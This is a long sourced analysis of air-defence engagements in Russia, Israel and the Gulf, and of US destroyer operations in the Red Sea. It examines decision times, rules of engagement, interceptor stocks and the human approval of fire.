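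Russia is filling the gaps with mobile fire groups like Ukraine's. In the army, these have grown from three soldiers to four and carry more kinds of weapon, according to Izvestia's *Многое МОГут* (2026). Many regions, even Primorye on the Pacific coast, are also forming groups of reservists to guard refineries and factories. Primorye's reservists sign a three-year contract, live at home, keep their jobs and serve only in their own region, Gazeta.ru reported in *В Приморском крае создается отряд для защиты объектов инфраструктуры от беспилотников* (2026). The pro-government newspaper Vzglyad suggested in *В борьбу с украинскими дронами вступает народное ополчение* (2026) arming the reservists with old guns from storage, even Maxim machine guns, a nineteenth-century design.

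It is hard to tell how well these groups work. The defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, reported in *Стальные охотники* (2026) that the Leningrad region had shot down almost 500 drones since January, most of them with these groups. It also reported that the groups train for three to four weeks. An instructor said gunners find it very hard to judge a drone's distance against the sky, because they may face drones with a two-metre wingspan one day and a five-metre wingspan the next.

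Russian crews say they have up to five seconds to react and shoot, according to an unsourced item on the Russian news aggregator MirTesen. Ukrainian gunners report a similar reaction time against jet-powered Shaheds, which fly up to four times as fast as Ukraine's drones. Russian crews probably have so little time because Ukraine's drones fly low, and a drone just above the treetops is visible only briefly.

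Most of the reservists guard a fixed site, so a drone may not come under machine-gun fire until just before it reaches its target. In an exercise in the Vladimir region, east of Moscow, a group set out for its firing position when the alarm came and met the drone on the way, according to 33live.ru's *Как готовятся служить на территории 33 региона бойцы подразделения «БАРС»*. The Russian war correspondent Yevgeny Poddubny says that Russia is starting to place groups along the drones' routes, as Ukraine does.

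### Who gives permission to fire

Russia hasn't published its rules of engagement, and what is known about permission to fire comes from scattered remarks in Russian media. In News.ru's *В ЛНР создали радиосеть для уничтожения украинских дронов* (2026), a battery commander in the occupied Luhansk region described directing several mobile groups over a shared radio network. Crews report what they hear and see, and he works out where the drones are coming through and moves a group there if necessary. Crews near St Petersburg learn the target's type and heading before they set out. These accounts resemble Ukraine's practice, but none mentions whether crews need separate permission to fire.

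The makers of the Pantsir and the Tor advertise automatic modes that can detect, track and engage targets with little or no help from the crew. No reliable public evidence shows how often Russian crews use these modes against drones, or whether an officer has to approve each launch. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russian doctrine limits AI to processing sensor data and advising commanders, and leaves the decisions to the commanders.

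Automation is furthest along in the interceptor drones. The Yolka, which army fire groups already use, steers itself into the target in the last part of its flight, according to the military commentator Yuri Knutov in Vzglyad. The newspaper also describes a launcher called Tsiklop, which holds two to ten Yolkas and has a camera that can recognise an object with a two-metre wingspan from 3 km away. A Ukrainian drone flying at 150 km/h covers that distance in 72 seconds. In that time, an operator who needed 20 seconds per target could approve three launches, or fewer if he had to allow for the Yolka's flight time.

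The Tsiklop can also launch several Yolkas at once against a swarm, and its operator can control it remotely. Vzglyad doesn't explain whether the operator approves each launch or the whole salvo. It cites Alexander Asafyev, a military analyst at a Moscow university, who thinks the entire defence against long-range drones should ideally be automatic or semi-automatic, partly because he believes automation would make a reservist crew about as effective as a professional one.

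Approval time may be a smaller problem around Moscow than one would expect from the number of drones. The 321 drones that reached the approaches on 17 November arrived over 14 hours, an average of one every two and a half minutes. If 50 had arrived together, the crews would have had six minutes to act over a 15 km stretch, and three operators each taking 20 seconds per approval would have been enough. But this assumes that radar had already detected every drone, and that the batteries had 50 missiles ready and could guide them all in time.

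### How many drones get through

Thomas Withington, an associate fellow at RUSI, told the Associated Press that, as a rule of thumb, 10% of drones hit their targets. If that held on 16 November, and if the ministry's count of 1,336 drones stopped is right, Ukraine launched almost 1,500 drones and about 150 hit their targets.

The 2025 RUSI paper gives a similar figure, according to Militarnyi. Ukrainian officers told the researchers that when they sent 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site, about ten usually reached it. This may not be independent support, because Withington belongs to the same institute and may have been drawing on these interviews. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, a raid of 100 costs Ukraine $2 million to $8 million. Ten hits can justify that cost at a refinery, where a small warhead can start a large fire.

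Withington called the contest "a game of averages", in which launching more drones means more get through. This assumes that a constant 10% get through. If a defence instead has only enough missiles to stop 90 drones, ten will get through in a raid of 100 and 60 in a raid of 150. The officers' estimate that about ten get through in raids of either size fits a constant share better. Yet they also said they often had to send more than 100 drones along a single route to exhaust the defences there before sending cruise missiles or larger drones. That tactic only makes sense if the defences have a limit, which probably varies from site to site.

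Ukraine's General Staff claims that Ukraine stops 91% of Russia's non-jet drones, close to the rate Withington's rule implies for Russia. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Ukrainian one includes decoys and drones lost to jamming, while Withington counted hits on targets. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov has conceded that no system can provide complete protection "against such massive strikes", but the Russian government gives no percentage.

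### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine avoided the long flight by launching drones from near several Russian air bases. Its agents had hired Russian drivers, who didn't know what they were carrying, to bring wooden sheds there on flatbed trucks. The roofs opened and 117 quadcopters took off, each the size of a medium pizza box and carrying just over 3 kg, according to Scientific American. Ukraine's security service claims that they hit 41 aircraft. By conservative counts, they destroyed a dozen or more bombers.

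Defences layered along a 500 km route didn't help against this attack, because the drones took off behind almost all of them. Quadcopters flying at 60 km/h from a truck 3 km from the runway would arrive in three minutes. An operator who saw them take off would have time to approve nine interceptions. One who first noticed them 500 metres away would have 30 seconds, enough to approve one. Approving each target would have failed at that range, and a gun authorised in advance to fire without those approvals would have had a better chance. It would also have needed a sensor that could pick out a drone the size of a pizza box above roofs and trees, and it would have been firing towards public roads. Accounts of the attack don't establish whether the bases had any such weapon.

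Jamming would not have solved the problem either, because the quadcopters' backup software had been trained on pictures of Russian bombers and could choose where on the aircraft to strike.

### Closing airports and cutting mobile internet

Russian authorities also try to make the defenders' work easier by suspending or restricting flights. Without airliners around, the crews have fewer tracks to check and can identify the rest more quickly. During the raid of 16 to 17 November, all Moscow airports suspended operations, according to UA.News' *Russia reported the largest-scale drone attack to date*. On 2 December three of them restricted flights. But Sobyanin's counts cover 13 or 14 hours a night, and a closure that long would stop most of a day's flights.

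Since 2025, regional authorities have also cut mobile internet during drone alerts. Ukrainian drones can use mobile networks to navigate or to stay linked to their pilots, and the Spiderweb quadcopters were reportedly controlled over Russian networks. A shutdown might send some drones off course, but it doesn't stop drones that navigate by themselves or give air defence crews more time to decide.

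Russia closes airports during drone alerts and reopens them afterwards, whereas Ukraine keeps its airspace closed to civilian flights. Russian air defence crews must therefore be sure the last airliner has landed before they treat every unknown track as a drone. In December 2024 Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny during a drone alert.

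## What limited the defence of Israel and the Gulf states against Iran's barrages?

Ukraine and Russia defend mostly against slow drones, nearly every night. Iran has attacked less often but with many more ballistic missiles, which climb on a rocket motor and then fall towards the target at several times the speed of sound. According to Cicurel (2026), in *The Eroding Shield*, they reach Israel in 12 to 15 minutes and Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in three to ten minutes. A Shahed drone takes more than nine hours to fly the 1,700 km to Israel.

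The table covers Iran's four large attacks since 2024. Most figures for the first three come from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). The October 2024 launch count is a range that covers both Israeli and American statements. The 2026 figures are from Cicurel, who works for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington think tank that promotes military cooperation with Israel.

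| Attack | Launched | Reported hits |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024, one night | about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles, 170 drones | about 9 |
| October 2024, one evening | about 180 to 200 ballistic missiles | 44 or 45 |
| June 2025, twelve days | about 500 ballistic missiles, plus drones | 50 to 60 by missiles |
| From 28 February to late March 2026 | about 1,560 ballistic missiles, 3,770 drones, 28 cruise missiles | over 90 by missiles, over 180 by drones |

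### April 2024: hours of warning

Iran meant its drones and cruise missiles to distract the defenders from its ballistic missiles, according to the Institute for the Study of War. But the drones took hours to arrive, and in that time the United States, Britain, France, Jordan and Israel got aircraft into the drones' path.

Stein's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* reconstructs the night from interviews with American personnel who took part. Planners guessed the drones' routes and divided the airspace into northern, middle and southern corridors, with four fighters in each. The F-15Es in two of the corridors carried eight missiles each and the F-16s in the third carried six each, so the twelve jets had 88 missiles for about 170 drones.

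A Shahed flies about as fast as a speeding car, and a crew could mistake one for the other on radar. With some 20 targets on the screen, the crew checked a moving map for roads near each one, then looked for headlights through an infrared camera. If the target met the rules of engagement, they fired. In effect the crew held a standing authorisation, but a person examined every target. Stein's interviewees don't mention calling a higher command before each shot, though they may have left it out.

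The jets fired all their missiles within 20 minutes. For an F-15E, that is one missile every two and a half minutes, including search, identification and launch. The crews then passed their targets to other jets waiting on alert. They could also let some drones fly past, then turn round, catch up and start again. They therefore had enough time, although one crew member described the crews as exhausted afterwards.

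The coalition mostly used other weapons against the ballistic missiles. American ships fired SM-3 interceptors, which hit their targets above the atmosphere, and Israel used its own Arrow system. The US military planned its part centrally, but the Navy, Army and Air Force each fought largely on their own. Israel planned its defence separately, agreed with the Americans on little more than who would fly where, and did not let its pilots use the same radio frequency as the Americans.

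The allies helped each other find drones. American jets sent target positions over a data link to British pilots, whose older radars were poor at detecting slow, low-flying objects. Israel used its F-35s to locate drones for older jets that carried the missiles, and relied on attack helicopters and the Iron Dome system closer in.

Stein also describes a ground defence at the Al Tanf base in Syria, where a launcher held only two Coyotes, which are small American interceptors. The operator had to fire both at one target to be reasonably sure of a kill, and the launcher was then empty for about 45 minutes while it was reloaded.

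Israel's military claimed that the defenders had intercepted 99% of the drones and missiles. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, treat this success as only apparent. If nine of about 320 weapons landed, 97% of all the weapons and a little over 92% of the ballistic missiles failed to get through. Some of the missiles that failed to get through probably malfunctioned, since Iran switched to more reliable ones for its next attack.

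### October 2024 and June 2025: minutes of warning

On 1 October 2024 Iran attacked without the drones and cruise missiles it had used in April. This removed the hours of warning, although intelligence services had probably seen the attack coming. Iran also launched from several bases in close succession, so Israeli crews had no time to reload, and it aimed most of the missiles at a single target, the Nevatim airbase. Thirty-two missiles got through there, compared with four in April. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that Iran sent more missiles at the base than its defences could engage.

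Israel's military credited "high-quality defenses" with the limited damage, but shelters and dispersal also helped. No aircraft at Nevatim was damaged, even though one missile hit a hardened F-35 shelter. If 44 or 45 of 180 to 200 missiles landed, 22% to 25% got through, three times the share in April. Some may have fallen where Israel saw no reason to stop them, so the share may overstate how often interception failed.

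Faster approval could have helped at Nevatim only if some launchers still had missiles when the engagement window closed. Because of Iran's timing, many probably had none left.

In June 2025, Israel's air force attacked Iran's launchers on the ground, and no Iranian salvo was as large as the one in October. The United States had also stationed two THAAD batteries in Israel. THAAD intercepts ballistic missiles in the upper atmosphere or just above it, and each battery holds 48 interceptors. American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, over three full batteries' worth, and about 80 SM-3s, according to officials quoted by the *Wall Street Journal*.

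About 10% to 12% of the Iranian missiles landed. Newser's *Iran Got Better at Outsmarting Israel's Missile Shield* (2025) reported that the share rose from 8% in the first half of the war to 16% in the second, according to JINSA's data. Iran may have learned where the defence was weak. But Israel also lets missiles fall on open ground, and American officials said it was saving interceptors by the end of the war, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that more interceptors missed.

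### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing at more than a dozen countries. The heaviest day in the Gulf was 1 March, with 867 drones and 339 missiles, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. They came in waves, averaging one every 72 seconds over the day. The daily total then fell to between 190 and 392 for the rest of the first week.

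The UAE detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles from 1 to 8 March, which was 55% of all the weapons CSIS recorded in the Gulf states that week and 66% of the drones. Drones made up about 85% of the weapons aimed at the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but only about a third of those aimed at Qatar. By the ceasefire of 8 April, the UAE had officially reported intercepting 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles, according to the Elrom Center at Tel Aviv University.

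The coalition divided the work much as it had in April 2024, but over a far larger area. Patriot batteries protected bases and ports from ballistic missiles, with a few THAAD batteries at the most valuable sites. Fighters and helicopters hunted drones, while guns and short-range missiles fired at those that came close. American destroyers covered the edges of the area from the Arabian Sea and the Mediterranean, but no American warship able to fire interceptors at ballistic missiles was inside the Gulf before the ceasefire, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

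In March, Cicurel put the interception rate for the whole region above 90%. Some Gulf states reported rates of 80% to 90%. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that no one had independently verified these rates, and that it was unclear whether they included American interceptions.

Iran's drones made about twice as many hits as its ballistic missiles because Iran launched more than twice as many of them. Cicurel counts more than 180 hits from 3,770 drones (about 5%) and over 90 from 1,560 ballistic missiles (about 6%). These totals don't support his claim that drones also evaded interception at higher rates. The counts of launches and hits may cover slightly different days, and a hit is not the same as a failed interception, so the two rates are best treated as roughly equal.

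The trend was worse against Israel. Its defences stopped almost 90% of the roughly 650 medium-range missiles Iran launched at the country, according to Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war*, an article by Ralph Savelsberg of the Netherlands Defence Academy. But the share that hit populated areas rose from 3% in the first two weeks to about 27% between 13 and 22 March, when most waves contained fewer than ten missiles. If slow approvals had been letting missiles through, fewer should have got through when the waves were smaller. Cicurel blames missiles with cluster warheads, which release 24 to 80 small bombs high above the ground, and Israel's decision not to intercept all of these missiles.

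The war did not end with the April ceasefire. A second truce in June collapsed within weeks, and on 18 November Bahrain reported its third interception of the week, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gulf tensions escalate after US strikes Iranian island* (2026).

### Who could authorise fire in the Gulf

Before the war, the defenders prepared to share information and decide together which targets to engage. In January 2026 US Central Command, the military command for the Middle East, opened an air-defence cell with its partners at Al Udeid airbase in Qatar. It also placed American officers in the Gulf states' command centres.

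Each country still owned its launchers and interceptors. Cicurel recommends a formal arrangement under which the best-placed battery fires, whichever country the missile is heading for, which suggests that none existed in March. A battery could therefore run out of interceptors while one in a neighbouring country still had some. Sharing radar data helped even without shared firing, because two countries that see the same track are less likely to waste interceptors on it, as Rose explains in *Air and Missile Defense in the Gulf*. Rose, who negotiated on missile defence with the Gulf states for the Obama administration, says that political rivalry often held up integration more than technology did.

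The defenders haven't published how many people had to approve a launch or how often batteries fired in automatic mode. The formula N = mT/τ still shows where approval would have been hardest. If a ballistic missile flies for five minutes and the crew has two minutes left (T) after radar has formed a track, one operator (m) who needs 20 seconds per approval (τ) can handle six missiles (N). A salvo of 30 would require five operators.

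Drones allow more time, even close to Iran. A radar antenna ten metres above the ground can see a Shahed flying at 30 metres from about 35 km away. If interceptors must be launched before the drone comes within 5 km, defenders have about ten minutes, in which one operator could approve 30 interceptions. This assumes that the radar detects the drone as soon as it clears the horizon, which often didn't happen in the Gulf. Crowded skies also made the decisions harder. On 1 March Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es.

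### Cost against cost

A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a Shahed about $50,000, as Korte (2026) reported for the newspaper Stars and Stripes.

The UAE's first eight days show what the imbalance would mean if a defence relied on Patriots alone. Suppose it had fired two at each of the 246 missiles and one at each of the 1,422 drones:

- The missiles would have required 492 interceptors, which cost about $2 billion. Factories would need nine months to replace them at the current rate of about 650 a year.
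- The drones would have required 1,422 interceptors at a cost of $5.7 billion. At $50,000 each, the drones cost Iran about $71 million, so the defender would have spent 80 times as much as the attacker.
- Together that is 1,914 interceptors, or 82% of the 2,330 of the newest type (the PAC-3 MSE) that the United States owned before the war.

This is why the Gulf states mostly used aircraft, helicopters and short-range weapons against drones, although Savelsberg reports that some defenders fired Patriots at them. Firing two interceptor drones of the kind Ukraine uses, at $2,000 to $4,000 each, at every attacking drone would have cost between $6 million and $11 million. The United States sent 10,000 Merops interceptors to the region to shoot down drones.

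This could be a sensible choice. The Pentagon put the damage from one strike on the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain at about $200 million, the price of 50 Patriots. In money alone, a shot is worth taking if

q × D > c

where q is the chance that the drone would otherwise hit, D is the damage it would do, and c is the cost of the interceptor. A drone with a one-in-ten chance of causing $50 million in damage justifies a $4 million missile. Tom Karako, who directs CSIS's Missile Defense Project, made this argument in Breaking Defense's *Iran’s targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a ‘big freaking deal’*. He insists that defenders should look at what an interception protects, but he concedes that they still have to be able to afford it.

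A Patriot fired at a drone is no longer available for a ballistic missile, which a cheap interceptor can't stop. The formula leaves out this loss, which is the most important one in a long war. Extra money would not have solved the problem quickly, because a replacement Patriot takes more than three years to arrive.

### How fast the stocks ran down

The US military keeps its inventories secret, so the estimates below come from CSIS, which works from budget documents and public statements. The Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the CSIS figures for the Patriot, and The War Zone reprinted those for THAAD. Korte reported the July numbers.

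| US interceptor | Before the war | Used by 8 April | Left in late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 759–827 |
| THAAD | about 400, later revised to 452 | 190–290 | 234–278 |

The Gulf states were probably worse off. Cicurel estimates that by late March, Bahrain had used about 87% of its Patriot missiles, the UAE and Kuwait about 75%, Qatar about 40% and Saudi Arabia about 10%. His figures depend on assumptions about each country's stock and how many interceptions American forces made, so they could be far from the true values. The differences between countries matter more than the exact values, because Saudi Arabia's unused missiles did not help defend Bahrain.

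American officials dispute that there was a shortage. Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, said in July that the military had "everything it needs". At the April ceasefire, the think tank CSIS also thought the United States had enough missiles to keep fighting Iran under any plausible scenario, and its *Last Rounds?* placed the risk in future wars. CSIS was less confident after the fighting resumed. Its *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* warns that low stocks may force the United States and its partners "to take more risks with interceptions".

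Production can't catch up soon. The army has asked for 3,203 Patriots in its 2027 budget, but the factories won't begin delivering them until May 2029. About half of current output goes to other countries, and 17 countries besides the United States and Ukraine use the missile.

### Letting some threats through

Missile defences have long saved interceptors by predicting where each warhead will fall and ignoring those that will land in the desert or the sea. This doesn't put anyone in danger if the prediction is right.

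In March 2026 Israeli officials acknowledged that the air force was choosing not to shoot at some cluster bomblets, because each did less harm than a large warhead and interceptors were scarce. Bomblets can't penetrate a hardened shelter, but they killed nine or ten people in Israel who were outside one. Savelsberg suspects that Israel was also rationing the Arrow-3, its best interceptor for stopping a cluster missile before it releases its bomblets. If so, the two ways of saving interceptors worked against each other, because each cluster missile that an Arrow-3 didn't stop in space could release dozens of new targets over a city.

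Rationing interceptors means having a standing instruction not to fire at some missiles. Someone has to set that rule before the attack, because there is no time to weigh the risk to one neighbourhood against next week's stock of interceptors while a missile is falling. An automated system could apply the rule as easily as a crew could, but it couldn't decide how much risk to accept.

### Did sensors, interceptors or decisions run short first?

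Iran attacked the sensors from the start. Within days it had hit the AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar in Qatar, worth about $1.1 billion, and an AN/TPY-2 radar in Jordan of the type that guides THAAD. By late March its strikes had damaged radars or communications at seven American sites. Cicurel calls the sensors the most vulnerable part of the defence, and thinks Shaheds reached some of the radars because sensors built to watch for high-flying aircraft can't reliably detect low-flying drones.

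Losing a radar also slows the defence and uses up more interceptors. A medium-range missile separates in flight into a warhead section and a spent booster, and the defenders must tell them apart, predict where the warhead will fall and choose an interceptor. Savelsberg explains that this takes longer with more objects in the air, and longer still with fewer radars. If the defenders remain unsure, they fire more interceptors than they need, which can leave them short of ammunition.

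Karako also thinks sensors matter most against drones. "The killing part is not the hard part," he told Breaking Defense. He thinks the hard part is detecting and classifying drones in the short time after they appear over the horizon. But when asked what worried him most, he named the number of defensive weapons, above all against drones. Rose also sees the shortage of interceptors as the main structural weakness. By 5 March, less than a week into the war, Gulf officials were warning that stocks were running low.

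These commanders and analysts mostly cite a shortage of interceptors as the main limit against ballistic missiles. Against drones they mostly cite detection, followed closely by a shortage of cheap weapons. None says that human decision-making was the first limit. Karako comes closest, because classifying a drone is partly a decision, but he doesn't claim that crews had the information and then approved the shot too late.

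Outsiders can estimate missile stocks from budget papers and spot a burnt-out radar on a satellite image, but only the armed forces' own logs would show that an interception failed because a person hesitated. Commanders also have more reason to talk about missile shortages than slow crews, because shortages help them get money.

Fixing one limit on the defence can also expose another. After April 2024 the US Air Force began fitting its jets with laser-guided rockets that cost about as much as a Shahed. According to Stein, a jet can carry 42 of them as well as its eight missiles, but the pilot has to guide each rocket to its target separately. At that April night's pace of two and a half minutes per shot, firing all 42 would take an hour and three quarters, during which a Shahed flies more than 300 km. The time the pilot needs to guide each rocket could therefore limit the defence before the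 ammunition runs out.

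## How did warship crews decide when to fire in the Red Sea?

The defenders of the Gulf have not said how long their crews took to approve a launch, but American destroyer captains have given figures for theirs. From October 2023 they protected merchant ships, Israel and their own vessels against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls Yemen's capital and about a third of the country. The Houthis attacked with drones, explosive boats, cruise missiles and anti-ship ballistic missiles, which nobody had used in combat before. By June 2025, after a long American bombing campaign, the two sides were observing a ceasefire, according to Fabey's *CENTCOM official notes US naval freedom of navigation in Red Sea*.

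### From a track to an order

A destroyer's crew fights from the combat information centre, a dim room full of screens where 10 to 20 sailors stand watch. A tactical action officer leads them, according to The War Zone's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*. The ship's Aegis combat system links the radar, the software that processes tracks and the missile launchers.

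The captains who sailed with the aircraft carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower could fire without asking their admiral for permission, known as "batteries release". In *Ike Carrier Strike Group and Red Sea Crisis* (2024), the group's commander explains that salvos arrived too fast for one person to make every decision.

The captains in turn relied on their watch officers. Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney said he needed "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers and watch teams (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). He did not say outright that they could fire without him, but he had to sleep during a deployment of almost eight months, and there would be no time to wake him if a ballistic missile was fired at the ship.

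Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of US Central Command, told CBS that a captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a missile travelling at 3,000 miles an hour. Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason said his crew could see one "anywhere from one to two minutes out", according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. At that speed, the missile would then be 80 to 160 km away. Establishing the track and flying the interceptor out presumably take up the rest of the time.

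Robertson put the time to decide at 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish." He said his crew had to determine whether the missile was inbound, whether it was within reach of the ship's weapons, and whether anyone on deck could get hurt when the ship fired.

His list doesn't include whether the missile is hostile. That is the hardest thing to decide in most interceptions, but the question hardly arose here because nobody else in the area was firing ballistic missiles from Yemen. It does arise with drones. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Interoperability Lessons from the Red Sea* recounts that military lawyers had to consider how an uncrewed aircraft shows hostile intent, and whom a ship may defend besides itself. According to Seapower, CENTCOM said its forces identified 15 drones and judged them an imminent threat before destroying them one morning in March 2024.

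The captains also gave their figures from memory in interviews, and it is unclear whether they meant how long a decision takes or how long the crew has before the missile hits. If they meant the time available, their figures are no better evidence of how long a careful check takes than the Patriot crews' 15 seconds.

### How rehearsal saves seconds

Robertson told Navy Times that his crew used "pre-planned responses" and that their reactions became instinctive (Stancy, *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*). The crew had settled beforehand who would report what and which action would follow, so the officer in charge didn't have to work out a plan while the missile was in the air.

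The U.S. Naval Institute's *Red Sea Reality Strikes, Readiness Prevails* describes a crew's exchange during a 2016 Houthi attack on ships including the Mason. The tactical action officer called "Vampire", the code word for an incoming anti-ship missile, three times over the internal network. Each sailor on watch then gave a short report in the form the crew had practised.

Commanders also set airspace controls in advance, such as restricted zones. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who later led the Eisenhower's group, told Warrior Maven that these let crews manage a complicated fight without spending much time "sorting things out". An aircraft that keeps to its assigned zone is easier to recognise as friendly. Houthi reconnaissance drones could also warn crews of an attack. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, Hakimzadeh's predecessor, told CBS that one would often appear five or ten minutes before a missile.

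A pre-planned response resembles a standing authorisation, because much of the judgment happens before the attack. But with a pre-planned response, a person still confirms that the track is the kind the plan was written for.

### USS Carney, 19 October 2023

The Carney had come under CENTCOM's command the day before. At about four in the afternoon, Justin Parker, a radar technician, was in his quarters when he heard an order to clear the outer decks. Moments later he heard missiles launching and the ship's five-inch gun firing.

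The early counts of the engagement were wrong. That day, the Pentagon announced three cruise missiles and "several drones" (The War Zone, *USS Carney Shoots Down Missiles, Drones Fired From Yemen*, 2023). A day later, an unnamed official gave four cruise missiles and 19 drones (The War Zone, *USS Carney Shot Down More Missiles, Drones Over Longer Period*). The U.S. Navy later reported four land-attack cruise missiles and 15 drones over ten hours. That total of 19 matches the "19 threats" Robertson remembers, so the official probably gave the total as the number of drones.

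The 19 targets came over ten hours, an average of one every 32 minutes. They won't have arrived evenly, and the Navy hasn't published when each appeared or how long the crew had to fire at it. But even if all 15 drones had arrived together, an officer who took 20 seconds to approve each interception could have approved them all in five minutes, the time a slow drone takes to cover 15 km.

Who gave the orders is less clear. A Navy photograph shows Robertson in the combat information centre during the engagement, so he was present for at least part of it. The sailors describe a crew that identified targets and fired weapons as it had trained to, but none says whether Robertson approved each shot or left some to his officers.

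The attack's intended target may have made the legal question harder. The Pentagon later said the attack was headed for Israel, according to Navy Times' *How one warship thwarting a Houthi attack a year ago* (2024), but Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat* says the Houthis took aim at the ship. If the Pentagon was right, Robertson's crew was defending another country and could not simply rely on the ship's right to protect itself.

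### The combined attack of 9 January 2024

At about 9.15 in the evening, the Houthis launched 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and one anti-ship ballistic missile towards shipping lanes where dozens of merchant vessels were sailing. CENTCOM (2024) said its forces and their partners shot all of them down. The full statement, in Naval News' *U.S. and Royal Navy warships and jets repel major Houthi attack*, lists the defenders as fighters from the Eisenhower, the American destroyers Gravely, Laboon and Mason, and the British destroyer HMS Diamond. There were no reports of injuries or damage. Grant Shapps, then Britain's defence secretary, called it the largest Houthi attack in the Red Sea up to that point, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Navies thwart largest Houthi Red Sea attack*.

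CENTCOM didn't say how long the attack lasted, how far apart the weapons arrived, or which ship destroyed what. The horizon formula used for Ukraine's radars gives a rough estimate of the time available. This assumes that a ship's radar is 15 metres above the water, the drones fly at 30 metres and the cruise missiles at 10 metres, and interceptors must launch before the target comes within 5 km. The ballistic missile figures come from the captains.

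| Weapon | Speed | First visible at | Time to decide | Approvals at 20 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 180 km/h | 38 km | 11 minutes | 33 |
| Cruise missile | 970 km/h | 29 km | 88 seconds | 4 |
| Ballistic missile | 4,800 km/h | 80–160 km | 9–15 seconds | 0 |

If every weapon had come at one ship at once, a single officer would have needed about seven of the eleven minutes to check them all. He would have had to take them in the right order and drop whichever drone he was examining as soon as the ballistic missile appeared. Four destroyers and a squadron of jets shared the targets, so each ship had about five or fewer.

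Coordinating between ships also takes some time, but without it two ships may fire at the same missile while neither fires at the next. Sailors on the Laboon sometimes had seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire, according to AP's *US Navy faces its most intense combat since World War II* (2024). Ships also directed fighters, and the Laboon guided the Eisenhower's jets to nine shootdowns during its deployment, according to Hakimzadeh in Osborn's *How the Navy's USS Laboon Destroyed 13 Houthi Drones, 6 Missiles*.

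People probably authorised all of these interceptions. CBS reported a month later that crews decide in the combat information centre whether to fire at a missile or drone, and there is no published evidence that any ship fired automatically on 9 January.

### USS Gravely, 30 January 2024

Three weeks later a missile came closer to hitting an American warship than any weapon in the January raid had. CENTCOM said that the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile at about 11.30 p.m. and that the Gravely shot it down without damage. Al-Monitor (2024) reported that the Houthis claimed to have fired "several".

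CENTCOM's account left out how close the Houthi missile had come to USS Gravely. Officials told CNN that it got within a mile, whereas American destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). A senior defence official confirmed that the ship had used its Phalanx, a gun with its own radars that can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, which no ship had needed to do before in the campaign (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024).

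A cruise missile flying at 970 km/h covers eight miles in about 50 seconds and a nautical mile in seven, which is less than the shortest decision time any of the captains mentioned. Seven seconds would be enough for the Phalanx, which can detect a fast incoming object and fire without human permission, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. The Navy hasn't said whether the gun was in its automatic mode that night. If it was, the crew made their decision when they switched that mode on, perhaps hours earlier, and the gun then fired automatically under their supervision.

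The official declined to say why the ship's longer-range missiles hadn't stopped the target. The radar may have detected the missile late against the waves, an interceptor may have missed, or the crew may have hesitated. If CENTCOM is right that there was only one missile, the outer defences weren't saturated and failed for some other reason.

### Months on watch

Crews spent most of a deployment waiting. The Laboon's captain credited his ship with 13 drones and 14 missiles over eight or nine months, about three a month. The Carney had 51 engagements in six months, roughly two a week. On 3 April 2024 CENTCOM reported one ballistic missile and two drones fired towards the Gravely over about six hours.

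An officer with so few targets rarely has several waiting at once, but he can never assume that the next 15 seconds will be quiet. "It is every single day, every single watch," Captain David Wroe, who oversaw the destroyers, told AP, adding that some ships had been there for more than seven months. The Eisenhower's group had only one short port call, in Greece, in almost eight months at sea, according to CBS News. The U.S. Navy's *USS Gravely Returns from Unprecedented Deployment* (2024) reports that the Gravely was away for nine months.

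Crews also got better with practice. Sailors on the Mason told USNI News that the first weeks were tense and chaotic but that they later found a rhythm. Practice and tiredness have opposite effects, and the Navy has published nothing that shows which affected decision times more. Experience did not rule out grave errors. During the campaign, an American cruiser shot down a fighter from its own carrier group and a German frigate fired at an allied drone.

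### What the Navy changed

*Red Sea Combat Generates High-Velocity Learning* (Wade and Baker, 2017) describes how the Navy's warfare centre reconstructed earlier Red Sea engagements in detail from Aegis data, ship's logs and interviews with the sailors on watch.

During the new campaign, ships sent far more data and got answers while they were still deployed. The Mason sent the centre about five terabytes, according to USNI News' *Red Sea Combat Experience Helping Refine Surface Warfare Education, Say Navy Leaders* (2024). The centre replied with advice on how the combat system and the crew were performing and where each was weak, according to Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education* (2024). Robertson said that technicians and tactics instructors ashore had also helped the Carney adapt Aegis, Janes reported.

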